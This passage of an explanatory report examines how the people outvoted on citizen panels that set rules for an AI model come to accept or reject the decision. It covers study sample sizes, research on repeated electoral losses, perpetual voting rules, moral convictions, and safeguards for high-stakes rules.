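### How many losers a study needs

A study of losers' consent has to recruit many people who will turn out to be winners. The number of losers needed under each procedure is roughly:

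*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

Here *d* is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.3, the formula gives about 175 losers per procedure. If 38% of participants lose, the study needs 175 ÷ 0.38, or about 460 participants per procedure and 920 for the two procedures.

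| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Losers per arm | Participants per arm if 38% lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 460 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,030 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,130 |

Even an effect of 0.3 standard deviations may be optimistic. In the Swiss experiment, answers about accepting the decision had a standard deviation of about 2.6 on a 0-to-10 scale, so the effect would be roughly three-quarters of a point. Direct votes in the Swedish experiments raised acceptance by an average of 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to 0.6 points on the Swiss scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 760 participants per arm, of whom about 290 would be losers.

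A study that uses panels needs even more people, because members who have spent a weekend together tend to give similar answers. With *m* losers on each panel, the required number of losers is multiplied by *1 + (m − 1) × r*, where *r* is the correlation between the answers of losers on the same panel. If each panel has 50 members, of whom 19 lose, and *r* is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.9. The number of losers needed for each procedure then rises from 175 to 333, which takes 18 panels, and few companies would pay for that many. A cheaper design is to describe the procedures to members of the public and randomize which description each person reads, though this measures the reactions of onlookers rather than panelists.

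More reliable questions somewhat reduce the number of losers a study needs. An alpha of 0.93 for five items implies that each item alone has a reliability of about 0.73. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, random error in the answers raises the number needed to about 240 per arm with one such item, but only to about 190 with all five. *AI and Collective Decisions* made every participant lose, so it didn't have to recruit winners. Even so, each group had fewer than 50 people, so comparing two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

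Surveying a single panel still has some value. If all 38 losers answer, the survey shows what that group said, with no sampling error. But their answers are only weak evidence of what outvoted people in the wider public think, and even weaker evidence of whether a different procedure would have helped.

### What the outvoted do

Behavior can provide a check on survey answers. Along the Swedish railway, residents filed formal appeals and refused to give up their land. The line was supposed to open in July 2000, but less than two-thirds of it was complete by then. People who lose a vote about an AI system have fewer ways to hold up the result, but a company can watch for four kinds of behavior:

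| Behavior | What it may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the product | Rejection of the rule or the company | Price, a better rival, or less need for an assistant |
| Working around a rule | Rejection of the decision | Curiosity, unclear wording, or a need that the rule overlooked |
| Complaining | Rejection of the decision or procedure | A fault in the model, an organized campaign, or confidence that the company will listen |
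| Returning for the next round | Acceptance of the institution | Payment, free time, or interest in the next topic |

What counts as a workaround depends on the rule. If the panel had voted to keep the assistant silent on assisted dying, some of the 62 might have disguised their questions as research for a novel. Opponents of the actual rule can turn the topic off, but this isn't a workaround because the company gave them that option.

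Complaints are ambiguous because a person can object to a decision and still consent to it. A participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* said of an unwelcome result, "I have to honor and respect it", but added that this left room for protests and letters. The number of complaints also depends on whether people know how to make them. Grimes cites surveys in which two-thirds of Swedes felt able to write an official letter protesting a decision, up from less than half in 1968. If complaints had risen over those years, growing confidence could have been the reason. Likewise, a company that hides its complaint form will receive few complaints and learn little from them.

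Someone might also return to the next panel mainly to overturn the rule. That still counts as consent in Anderson and colleagues' sense, which is playing again.

Comparing losers with winners helps separate the effect of losing from causes that affect everyone. Suppose that 3% of each group normally stop using the assistant within three months, and that after the vote 7% of losers and 4% of winners do. The winners' one-point increase probably comes from causes that affect both groups, which leaves an extra three points among the losers. On a panel with 38 losers, three points is about one person, so this comparison needs a much larger sample of users. Those users would also have to let a researcher link their survey answers to their accounts, and people who distrust the company are both the least likely to agree and the most likely to leave.

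### Mistaking other things for consent

As in the Swedish experiments, losers' ratings of fairness will partly reflect their disappointment. The second round of the survey partly addresses this, because members rate the process before they know the result. If the future losers give it 5.5 before the vote and 4.2 afterwards, while the winners' rating stays at 5.5, most of the fall probably comes from losing. If the future losers already gave it 4.2 before the vote, the organizer should look for something wrong with the debate. Disappointment is also less likely to distort answers to factual questions, such as whether the member got to speak.

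Angry losers may stop answering surveys, which can make average acceptance appear to rise. Suppose that 26 of the 38 members rate their acceptance at 5 and the other 12 rate it at 2, for an average of 4.1. By February, nine of those 12 have stopped opening the researcher's emails. Nobody has changed their mind, but the average among the 29 who still answer is 4.7. The researcher should compare only people who answered both times, and report how many winners and losers dropped out. Calculating a worst case also helps. If the nine missing members had all fallen to 1, the average would have dropped from 4.1 to 3.8. Researchers should also plan for dropout when choosing a sample size. Hirschl and Hudson lost about half to two-thirds of their participants between surveys. If half drop out, a study that needs 460 participants per arm at the end has to start with 920 per arm.

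Some people who say they accept a decision have just given up. One participant told Fulay and colleagues, "I might not agree with it, but if you don't have a choice". In Grimes's account of the rational-choice explanation of consent, a resident who accepts the railway may have decided that an appeal would cost more than they could gain from it.

The resignation item in the sample survey will identify some of these people. The researcher can identify more by making it easier to object. For example, the company could offer a random half of the losers a one-click way to request an earlier review of the rule, and promise to hold the review if enough people ask. If most of those who said they accepted the rule click at once, their acceptance probably depended on having no easy way to object. The company has to keep its promise, or the losers will have another reason to distrust it.

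Losers can also easily promise to comply with a rule that doesn't affect them. A better test is whether they will give up a little money to oppose it. The researcher could pay each member $20 for completing the survey and let them give any part of it to a campaign against the rule. Someone who gives nothing may just want the money, so the researcher should offer some members, chosen at random, an unrelated charity instead. If losers give much more to the campaign than to the charity, they are still willing to pay to fight the decision, whatever they wrote on the survey. They may still accept the panel's right to make the decision, so the researcher should also invite them to the next panel and record who attends.

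## When the same people keep losing

The 38 panelists have lost one vote. If the company later asks about political persuasion, romantic role-play and medical advice, people who think like them may lose those votes too. Political theorists call a group a persistent minority if it loses most or all decisions because its members are few and agree with one another. Most studies of repeated losing find that a further defeat reduces goodwill somewhat, but their results differ on how much it falls and which attitudes worsen.

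### Three mock referendums in Ireland

Kern and colleagues studied repeated losing in an experiment. In early 2019, 2,146 Irish adults voted online on three proposals then headed for real referendums: a shorter wait for divorce, a lower voting age, and the removal of a passage in the constitution about women's life within the home. After each vote, participants were told whether a majority of several thousand other people had voted the same way. The researchers had assigned these results at random, and they told everyone so at the end. Random assignment matters because people who keep losing real elections may have distrusted the system to begin with.

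After the first vote, losers scored 1.79 points lower than winners on a seven-point scale of willingness to accept and comply with the decision. That equals 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale of the Swedish experiments, close to the average effect of the outcome there. Among people who lost the third vote, having lost one earlier vote reduced acceptance further, and having lost both reduced it about twice as much.

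The other attitudes looked like this after all three votes:

| Losses | People | Fairness of the process (1 to 7) | Frustration (0 to 1) | Change in satisfaction with democracy (0 to 10) | Change in political trust (0 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 5.82 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| One | 799 | 5.62 | 0.14 | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| Two | 808 | 5.31 | 0.25 | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Three | 256 | 5.09 | 0.32 | +0.21 | −0.41 |

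Each lost vote lowered people's fairness ratings by a similar amount, between 0.20 and 0.31 points, although Kern and colleagues had expected later losses to lower them more than earlier ones. Even people who lost all three votes rated the process well above the scale's midpoint of 4.

Compared with people who had never lost, only those who had lost three times had significantly lower political trust and satisfaction with democracy. The differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and satisfaction rose even in this group, though less than in the others. It isn't clear that the third loss is a turning point, because average trust fell slightly with each loss and the drop between two losses and three is small enough to be due to chance.

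People who lost three times were also the only ones who never won, so the experiment can't show whether their support fell because of the third loss or because they had no win to offset it. An organizer would hold fewer votes in the first case and make sure that everyone wins occasionally in the second. A fourth vote would help separate the two explanations, because some people would then have lost three times and won once.

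The three votes also came minutes apart, and none changed anything. Kern and colleagues point out that these features could bias the results in opposite directions, since real losses have consequences but people also have time to get over them. They cite a 1999 study by Michael Morrell in which American college students discussed and voted on three issues over four weeks. Students who got the outcome they wanted were no more satisfied with it or committed to it than those who didn't. But Morrell did not assign wins and losses at random or compare repeated losers with occasional ones.

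### Repeated defeats in real elections

Daniller and Mutz (2019), in *The Dynamics of Electoral Integrity*, surveyed the same Americans before and after the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. They asked whether elections were fair, whether elections made the government listen, and whether the best candidates won or just those with the most money. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Barack Obama won the first two elections, so the researchers could compare people who backed him twice with people who opposed him twice:

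| Change in score after the election | Won both times (613 people) | Lost both times (576 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| 2012 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The second loss did over three times as much damage as the first, and the damage lasted longer. By October 2012, the people who had lost in 2008 had returned to their original level. Those who lost in 2012 fell from 0.49 to 0.40 after the election, and to 0.36 by October 2016.

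However, the 2016 election casts doubt on whether repeated losing was the cause. The losing side's score fell by 0.07 that year, nearly as much as the 0.09 for all losers in 2012. Only 15 people in the panel had lost all three elections, so most of the 2016 losers must have been on the winning side at least once. They had an unusual grievance, since Hillary Clinton won the popular vote but lost the presidency. The comparison suggests that the circumstances of a defeat can matter as much as the number of earlier defeats.

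In most surveys from other countries, repeated losers are the least content. *The winner-loser gap in perceptions of electoral integrity in Germany* (2022) reports an especially wide gap in 2021 between winners and people who had lost two federal elections in a row. *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* (Curini, Jou and Memoli, 2011) finds that, across 31 countries, current losers were less dissatisfied with democracy if they had won before. *The Consequences of Repeatedly Losing on Legitimacy Beliefs* (Kern and Kölln, 2017) describes a similar result from Chang, Chu and Wu (2014), in which people who had won one of two elections were about equally satisfied whichever one it was, and people who had lost both differed from them.

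These results fit the second explanation of the Irish experiment, that having won at some point protects support. They are weaker evidence, because both studies relied on people's memory of how they had voted years earlier, and some people wrongly remember backing the winner. In the surveys that Curini and colleagues used, 49% of respondents said they had voted for the parties now in government, but only 45.9% of voters had.

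Kern and Kölln avoided much of this problem by following Dutch voters for six years. Repeated losers were no less satisfied with democracy than occasional losers, but they had 3.5 to 5.5% less trust in political institutions. Some of the occasional losers may have just won an election, which could account for part of the difference. Still, Dutch parties govern in coalitions and share power widely, so repeated losing should do relatively little harm there.

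Satisfaction fell in some of these studies and held steady in others, so an organizer who wants to know whether repeated losses are reducing support should measure trust and perceived fairness as well as satisfaction.

### Why a persistent minority has a complaint

Suppose the company puts ten questions to a panel of 100, and each vote splits 70 to 30. Whoever the losers are, the ten votes produce 300 individual losses. If people's opinions on each question are unrelated to their opinions on the others, each member loses three times on average, and fewer than one in 20 lose six times or more. If the same 30 people are in the minority every time, each loses ten times and the other 70 never lose.

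Majority rule counts every vote equally in both cases. In the first, nearly everyone can expect to win soon, which makes a loss bearable in Przeworski's account of democracy. In the second, the smaller bloc could stay at home without changing any result. The legal scholar Lani Guinier, whom Kern and colleagues quote, wrote that "even when rules are perfectly fair in form" they can exclude particular groups from meaningful participation. According to Kern and Kölln, the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that long exclusion from power gradually erodes a group's support for the whole political system.

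Daniller and Mutz note that losers often conclude that somebody has rigged the game, although two defeats in a row are no more suspicious than two tails in a row. But a fair coin comes up tails ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A bloc that loses ten votes in a row is right to think that something other than bad luck explains it, even if the explanation is only that its members are few and agree with one another.

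Votes on single questions make the problem worse. In an election, a party's supporters might dislike its tax policy and still be glad that it won. Srbinovska (2026), in *Structured Loss in Direct Democracy*, argues that referendums isolate issues that elections bundle together, so losers get nothing else to make up for a defeat. The same applies when a panel votes separately on each rule in a model specification.

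Not every minority deserves to win sometimes. If 30 people want the assistant to insult members of some religion, they should lose every time. Lackner and Maly (2021) accept a similar limit in *Perpetual Voting*, where they consider persistent losing especially undesirable if people value participation highly and nobody holds extreme views. Someone then has to decide which views are extreme, and the majority is poorly placed to do it.

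The research on repeated losing also covers only part of what real minorities experience. Kern and colleagues say they did not set out to capture systematic exclusion, and that disadvantaged groups have other reasons for distrust. A disabled panelist who has lost ten votes may also remember how banks, employers and hospitals have treated them, and might react more strongly than an Irish survey respondent who lost three mock referendums.

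### Taking turns over ten questions

Kern and colleagues recommend using referendums only occasionally, so that losers have a chance to become winners. This helps if opinions shift between votes, but not if a bloc of 30 faces the same 70 each time. A consensus rule could spare the smaller bloc many of its losses, but often by leaving the question undecided.

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, takes account of who lost earlier votes. People vote on one question at a time, without knowing what later questions will be. In a simple version called Perpetual Reset, everyone's vote starts with a weight of 1, and the option with the greatest total weight wins. A voter's weight grows by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win.

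For blocs of 70 and 30 that disagree about everything, the first four questions go like this:

| Question | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 1 = 30 | Larger |
| 2 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 2 = 60 | Larger |
| 3 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 3 = 90 | Smaller |
| 4 | 70 × 2 = 140 | 30 × 1 = 30 | Larger |

The weights after the fourth question are the same as after the first, so the pattern repeats. The smaller bloc wins three of the ten questions (3, 6 and 9), which matches its share of the panel.

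The change raises the total number of individual losses from 300 to 420, because each member of the smaller bloc now loses seven times instead of ten and each member of the larger bloc loses three times instead of never. But nobody loses more than twice in a row. If what matters to people is having won at some point, as the election surveys suggest, the change may be worth the extra losses.

The match between wins and size is partly luck. A bloc of 35 would win every second question, or five out of ten, because its doubled weight of 70 beats the other side's 65. A bloc of 26 would win as many as the bloc of 30. Lackner and Maly show that Perpetual Reset fails a basic test of proportionality, and they describe another rule, Perpetual PAV, which passes. It sets each voter's weight at *1 ÷ (wins + 1)*, so a voter who has won twice has a weight of one third. Under this rule, blocs of 30 and 35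 would each win three of the ten questions.

Perpetual PAV has a different weakness. It counts a voter's wins but not when they happened, so someone who won often at first can then lose for an unlimited time. Perpetual Reset does limit losing streaks, but its guarantee is weak for individuals. With *n* voters, it rules out a run of *2n − 2* losses, so on a panel of 100 it guarantees only that nobody loses 198 times in a row. The rule protects people who vote as a bloc much better than it protects someone with unusual opinions.

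### Objections to taking turns

The rule treats every question as equally important. The smaller bloc might win three questions out of ten, but only on minor matters like emoji, answer length and the assistant's name, and lose on assisted dying, political persuasion and children's safety. Another system, storable votes, lets people save votes for the questions they care about most. If the larger bloc used its votes as it received them and the smaller one saved its own, the smaller bloc would have 90 votes to the larger bloc's 70 by the third question, and could keep them until an important question came up. But people have to guess what the company will ask later. Lackner and Maly see this need for strategy as a drawback, and it would favor panelists who are good at it.

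Taking turns is also the wrong way to settle questions about rights. Suppose question 6 is whether the assistant may help a user find out if a neighbor is gay. The answer shouldn't depend on whose turn it is, and the neighbor gains nothing from the winning side's two previous losses. A company should settle such limits before the panel starts, as OpenAI does with the rules that no user can override. It should use turn-taking only for questions where either answer would be tolerable. People will still disagree about which questions those are. Opponents of the assisted-dying rule could reasonably say that it concerns the right to life and should never have gone to a vote.

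Voters can also gain by misstating their views. Suppose the first vote splits 70 to 30, and five members of the majority, confident of winning, vote against what they want. Their side still wins by 65 to 35, but the system records the five as losers and doubles their weight in the next vote. On the second question, 48 members are in favor, including those five, and 52 are against, with 15 of the real losers on each side. If everyone had voted honestly the first time, the weighted result would be 63 to 67 and the proposal would fail. With the five extra votes, it passes by 68 to 67. A secret ballot wouldn't prevent this. It would be harder if members couldn't predict the result, but people who have debated for a weekend can often guess.

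The organizer can also manipulate the rule by adding questions that everybody agrees on. After losing questions 1 and 2, the smaller bloc has a weight of 3 and is about to win. If the next question is whether the assistant should avoid insulting users, all 100 members vote yes and count as winners, so the smaller bloc's weight drops back to 1. It then loses the next contested vote by 70 to 30. An organizer who did this after every second loss could keep the bloc losing forever. Lackner's own solution, a rule called Perpetual Consensus, ignores unanimous decisions and is also proportional, but its calculation is more complicated and harder to explain to voters. A cruder remedy is to leave unanimous questions out of the count, though a question with 97% agreement would still reset the weight of most of the bloc.

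The rules in a model specification have to make sense together, unlike the dates a sports club chooses for its meetings. If one bloc wins on user privacy and the other wins on reporting suspicious behavior, the specification may contain incompatible instructions. Company staff would then have to choose between the two rules, and one bloc would lose the rule it had won.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people accept decisions more readily under perpetual voting. On question 3, 70 people would have to accept losing to 30, and many would probably call that undemocratic. The larger bloc's acceptance might fall by more than the smaller bloc's rises. Hirschl and Hudson's participants were, if anything, slightly less supportive of a constitution after a mixture of wins and losses, so spreading losses may not help. For now, a company should try turn-taking on minor questions, announce the rule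 to everyone beforehand, and survey both blocs afterwards.

### Keeping a record of losses

A company can find out whether it has a persistent minority without changing how it votes. It needs to track who loses across revisions of the specification, because losses that look unrelated within one revision may have fallen on the same people.

Perpetual voting assumes that the same people vote each time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers voters who miss some rounds, but still starts from a fixed list of voters. A company that recruits a new panel for every revision has no such list, so it has to track points of view instead of individuals. An outside researcher could do it like this:

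1. **Log every contested question.** Record the version and date, the options, the votes, the earlier rule, and who approved the final text. List near-unanimous decisions separately, because they make every group look successful.
2. **Group people by their views on other questions.** If the researcher groups them by how they voted on the question itself, the "no" group will have lost every rule that passed, whoever was in it. Asking every new panel the same ten or so background questions makes it possible to match its members with like-minded people on earlier panels.
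3. **Ask how much each question matters.** As in the acceptance survey, members should answer before the vote.
4. **Check old wins after every revision.** A company can delete or weaken a rule years after a group won it.

Srbinovska's project uses a similar method for Swiss popular votes. It estimates people's political positions from a household survey that ran from 1999 to 2024, then matches those positions to the results of past votes to score how often each person's side lost on prominent issues. The same approach would let a company estimate losses among users who never sat on a panel, if they answered the background questions.

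Suppose that the ten questions used Perpetual Reset and the record came out as follows:

| Invented record after ten questions | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Votes won | 7 | 3 |
| Wins vetoed by the company | 0 | 1 |
| Wins reversed in a later revision | 0 | 1 |
| Wins still in force | 7 | 1 |
| Wins on the bloc's three most important questions | 3 | 0 |
| Longest run of lost votes | 1 | 2 |

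The first row looks proportional. The fourth and fifth rows show that the smaller bloc kept almost nothing, and nothing it cared much about. If the company published only the vote counts, it could claim to have solved a problem that its own veto and later edits had brought back.

The Gini coefficient is a single figure that can help compare one year with another. It is 0 when everyone does equally well and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. For the number of votes each panelist won, it would be 0.30 under majority rule and 0.14 under Perpetual Reset. Lackner et al. use it as one measure of fairness between groups in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, which studies public votes on how to spend a budget over several years. Another of their standards, equal welfare for all groups, may be too demanding here, since it could require a group of 30 people to win as often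 as a group of 70.

There is no established number of losses at which a company should act. Three losses in a row is a reasonable point to look more closely, given the Irish results, though the evidence for that number is thin. The organizer could then ask members of the losing group which question they most want the next panel to consider, or check whether a user setting would give them what they want without affecting anyone else.

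Publishing the record is risky because people who hadn't noticed that they kept losing would find out. Srbinovska plans to test this by showing about 1,500 Swiss participants personalized ledgers of their losses. Until results are available, a company should expect publication to reduce trust somewhat, and weigh that against what would happen if the losing group compiled the record first.

The record should also include how many people from each group accept an invitation to the next panel. Lackner and Maly warn that voters who disagree with every outcome may eventually drop out. If half of the smaller bloc stopped coming and nobody replaced them, the next vote would split 70 to 15, and the majority would grow from 70% to 82% even though nobody had changed their mind. The company might mistake that for growing consensus.

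## When the stakes are high or the issue is moral

Some of the 38 believe that the assisted-dying rule will eventually contribute to a death. For them, losing this vote may matter more than losing ten votes about tone or answer length. When people see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, a fair procedure seems to do little to make them accept a decision that goes against their view, though it can still improve their opinion of the procedure.

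### Judging a trial by its verdict

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term "moral mandate" for a strong attitude, based on moral conviction, about a particular outcome. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, predicted that people with a moral mandate would judge a decision by whether they thought it was right, regardless of how the authority had reached it. If they thought it was wrong, they would search their memory for flaws in the procedure that could explain the mistake. People without a mandate would judge the outcome's fairness by the procedure.

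People apply their values selectively. Someone who cares deeply about the sanctity of life may have a moral mandate on abortion but not on capital punishment. An organizer therefore can't infer from panelists' religion or politics who has a moral mandate, and needs to ask each panelist before the vote how much they see the question as a matter of right and wrong.

In the main experiment, 136 students each read one of 12 newspaper accounts of a murder trial. Some accounts revealed that the defendant had bragged to friends about the killings, others revealed that another man had, and the rest left the defendant's guilt unclear. The detective seeking a search warrant either told the magistrate the truth or lied. The trial ended in either a conviction or an acquittal.

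Students' ratings of how fair the outcome was depended much more on whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt, which explained 41% of the variation, than on the procedure, which explained 3%. The procedure made a noticeable difference only when guilt was unclear, raising the average rating from −0.41 to 1.04 on a scale from −4 to +4 (p = .06).

A second experiment, with 123 students, used a more extreme contrast. The defendant was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead by a victim's father on the way into court. Students who knew whether he was guilty rated his death about the same in both cases. Those who didn't know rated it 0.35 after the trial and −1.29 after the shooting.

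These experiments are weaker evidence about the 38 than they seem. In the first, only about 23 students read about each procedure at each level of guilt, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The students also knew something the court didn't, so an acquittal could be a factual error. The 38 are convinced the panel was wrong, but they have no such proof.

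The paper's title also overstates the result, because due process did matter when students rated the fairness of the procedure instead of the outcome. The detective's honesty explained 17% of the variation in those ratings, slightly more than the 14% explained by whether the verdict was right.

### The dispute with Tyler

A real case gave Skitka's hypothesis more support. Elián González was a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami and father in Cuba fought over custody. In 2000, federal agents took him from the Miami house by force. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed a national sample of Americans before the raid, just after it, and on the day he later returned to Cuba. As Skitka and Houston describe the results, the strength of people's moral mandate best predicted whether they accepted the outcome. Accounting for how fair people had thought the authorities were before the raid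 did not significantly improve the prediction.

Napier and Tyler challenged this line of research in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008), questioning whether moral convictions cancel the influence of fair procedure on fairness judgments and acceptance. Skitka and Mullen replied that they do in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008), and defended their statistical methods. They wrote that among people with strong moral convictions, fairness judgments made before a decision have little or no effect on whether people accept it. But they granted that these early judgments sometimes predict how fair people later think the procedure was.

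Fairness ratings taken before a decision matter because later ratings partly reflect who lost. But a good early rating doesn't guarantee that the losers will consent. Skitka (2002) found that having a moral mandate on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions did not appear to threaten their position. So an opponent of assisted dying may consider a panel fair until it votes to allow the practice.

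When an issue is moral, some people distrust the authority before it decides. In a survey of 727 Americans about physician-assisted suicide, people with stronger moral convictions had less trust in the Supreme Court to rule on it. People who were more religious had more trust in the Court, so religious opponents may not be the hardest for an organizer to reach.

Tyler's side of the argument is stronger about institutions. Tyler and Meares (2014), in *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, argue that the perceived fairness of the Supreme Court's procedures shapes its popular legitimacy more than anything else does. Someone could respect the Court because its procedures seem fair and still reject its ruling on abortion.

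However, *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* (Robinson and Evans, 2025) found little sign of this benefit when people read about a single divisive case. In two experiments, Americans watched a video of a police chase or of a protest outside an abortion clinic, then read a court opinion about it. The opinion either weighed both sides respectfully or argued one-sidedly. In the first experiment, agreeing with the ruling improved perceptions of the judge's fairness four times as much as even-handed reasoning did, and in the second, ten times as much. Even-handed reasoning had no clear effect on support for courts in general, although a single opinion could change that support, depending on whether people agreed with the ruling.

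Anger over a moral loss can also affect unrelated behavior. In two experiments, Mullen and Nadler (2008) tested whether outcomes that violate people's moral standards make them break other rules. According to Robinson and Evans, participants who read about a trial outcome that went against their commitments were more likely to steal a borrowed pen.

### Euthanasia in Finland

The experiment closest to the panel's question took place in Finland in December 2017, while a parliamentary committee was considering a citizens' initiative to legalize euthanasia. In *A matter of life or death*, Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019) asked 1,243 Finns to imagine that a group of experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament had discussed legalization and recommended for or against it. Half of the participants also read a short argument for the recommendation. The argument for legalization was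 that nobody should have to endure intolerable pain against their will, and the argument against it was that euthanasia was a slippery slope.

People who got the recommendation they wanted rated the process about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Swedish begging survey, getting the preferred outcome from the council raised fairness ratings by 0.33. The measures differ, and a recommendation is less final than a decision, but the gap between winners and losers evidently isn't always unusually large when the subject is moral.

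Giving an argument widened the gap, as these averages of the published results show:

| Approval of the process (0 to 1) | No argument | Argument given |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation they wanted | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Recommendation they didn't want | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gap | 0.11 | 0.19 |

About three-quarters of the increase in the gap between winners' and losers' ratings came from winners becoming more approving. Losers' ratings hardly moved, which gives little support to Christensen and colleagues' suggestion that arguments can backfire by provoking people who disagree. A company shouldn't withhold its reasons because of this result, but it should expect a stock argument to have no effect on losers who have heard it many times. The researchers recommend answering people's specific concerns, though they did not test this.

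Experts scored somewhat higher than politicians on a six-item legitimacy scale. Among people who got an unwelcome recommendation, the averages were 0.43 for politicians, 0.44 for citizens and 0.47 for experts. These results give a company no reason to expect that a citizens' panel would settle a medical and moral question more acceptably than specialists would.

The experiment has two limitations that matter for the 38. About 71% of participants favored euthanasia and only 10% opposed it, so roughly seven in eight of the losers were supporters who had read a recommendation against it. Only about 60 were opponents who had read a recommendation to legalize it. The researchers also grouped people by which side they were on, not by how much they saw euthanasia as a question of right and wrong. The results therefore show how people react to losing on a moral issue, but they don't isolate the reactions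 of people who hold moral convictions about it.

### When the issue matters to the person

Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, separated issues by importance. They mailed descriptions of a risk policy to people in Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland, and 525 Americans and 759 Swiss returned usable answers. In the descriptions, officials and experts made the policy with either full public participation or none, and the policy either tightened or loosened controls.

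The Americans read about either the depletion of fish stocks and forests, which most people found personally important, or medical radiation, which most did not. Importance or some other difference between the topics could therefore explain the results. The Swiss all read about genetically modified food, and the researchers divided them by how important they found the issue, using questions such as whether it was a matter of personal conscience.

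The table covers only the important issue in America and the people who found the issue important in Switzerland. It shows differences in average ratings on five-point scales, calculated from the published results.

| What changed | Fairness of the process | Support for the decision-makers' efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Public participation, US | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Stricter policy, US | +0.32 | +0.63 |
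| Public participation, Switzerland | +0.33 | −0.08 |
| Stricter policy, Switzerland | +0.43 | +0.71 |

Public participation made the process look fairer to the Swiss, but it did not increase support for the decision-makers in either country. The policy itself mattered much more. Similarly, in the begging survey, a referendum improved losers' ratings of fairness but barely changed their acceptance of the decision.

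Earle and Siegrist conclude that fair procedures have strictly limited effects. But their "fair" procedure wasn't much fairer than their "unfair" one. In an earlier test, American students who read about the "fair" procedure rated its fairness 3.39 out of 5 on average, and other students who read about the "unfair" one gave it 2.83. The researchers also didn't ask which policy each person wanted, so they could not identify individual losers. Public participation had only small effects even when the issue was unimportant, so importance can't fully explain why procedure had so little effect.

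### Brexit, and leaders who deny defeat

Participants in these experiments did not have to live with the decision, but the losers of Britain's June 2016 referendum did. Leave won by about 52% to 48%, on a question that would shape where people could live and work for decades. The petitioners whom Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan describe wanted a second vote under stricter rules. Opponents marched, brought court cases and campaigned for another referendum for more than three years. Britain left the European Union in January 2020, after a general election gave a majority to a government that had promised to leave.

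Many of these losers rejected the decision but kept using the institutions, taking their case to Parliament, the courts and the voters. This is much of what Anderson and colleagues mean by playing again. But campaigners are not typical losers, and their activity doesn't show what quieter Remain voters thought. Voters also chose only whether to remain or leave, not what kind of relationship should follow, so losers could accept the result and still fight over what it meant. A panel can reduce this kind of dispute by voting on the exact wording of a rule, with examples of the answers it would produce.

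Losers also take cues from their leaders. Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms*, showed Americans statements in which Donald Trump attacked the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election. Among people who approved of Trump's performance as president, the statements reduced trust in elections, which losers' consent depends on, and increased the belief that the election was rigged. They did not measurably affect support for political violence or belief in democracy.

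The leaders who matter to an AI panel might be politicians, bishops or the heads of disability organizations. An organizer could ask them before the vote whether they consider the procedure fair, and publish enough records for outsiders to check later accusations. Nobody has tested whether these steps help. A disability organization that acknowledges the vote count but calls the rule dangerous is not denying defeat, and the company shouldn't treat it that way. A chief executive who loses a panel vote and then dismisses the panel as unrepresentative is much closer to denying defeat.

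### Which findings apply to which questions

Questions about AI behavior range from trivial to potentially catastrophic, and the evidence thins out as the stakes rise.

| Subject | Example | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Should the assistant use emoji? | The general experiments on procedure and voice |
| Politics | May it write messages for a campaign? | Robinson and Evans; Brexit; Clayton and colleagues |
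| Morality | Should it discuss assisted dying? | Skitka and Houston; Christensen and colleagues |
| Dangerous capabilities | How much may it tell a biologist about a deadly virus? | Earle and Siegrist, on controls over lesser risks |
| Human control | May it finish a task after someone orders it to stop? | No direct evidence |

The rows are only a first guess, because the same question can be trivial to one person and moral to another. A vote on tone could become a moral issue for someone who thinks a machine should never pretend to have feelings. Asking panelists beforehand whether they see a question as moral is more reliable than sorting questions by topic.

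In the last two rows, winning the losers' consent matters less. A mistake could harm huge numbers of people who never voted, and it might be impossible to reverse. If the panel adopts a dangerous rule, it would be better for the losers to keep objecting than to accept it.

Some of those losers may also know something the majority doesn't. A virologist who sees that a permitted answer would help someone make a weapon is in much the same position as a student who knew the defendant was guilty. A fair vote gives the virologist no reason to think the answer is safe. The organizer needs to get that knowledge to the other members before they vote, and to give specialists a way to stop the vote if they can't safely explain the danger to 100 people.

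### Safeguards for high-stakes rules

An organizer can use safeguards to limit what losers stand to lose. Researchers have rarely measured whether these safeguards make losers more willing to accept the decision, so the case for most of them rests on argument.

| Safeguard | How it could work | Does it raise losers' acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rights beyond the vote | No panel may let the assistant encourage suicide | Argument only |
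| Higher threshold | Loosening a safety limit takes two-thirds of the votes | Argument only |
| Trial period | The rule lapses unless a new panel renews it | Some indirect evidence |
| Conscience exemption | Nobody has to help build or offer what they think is wrong | Argument only |
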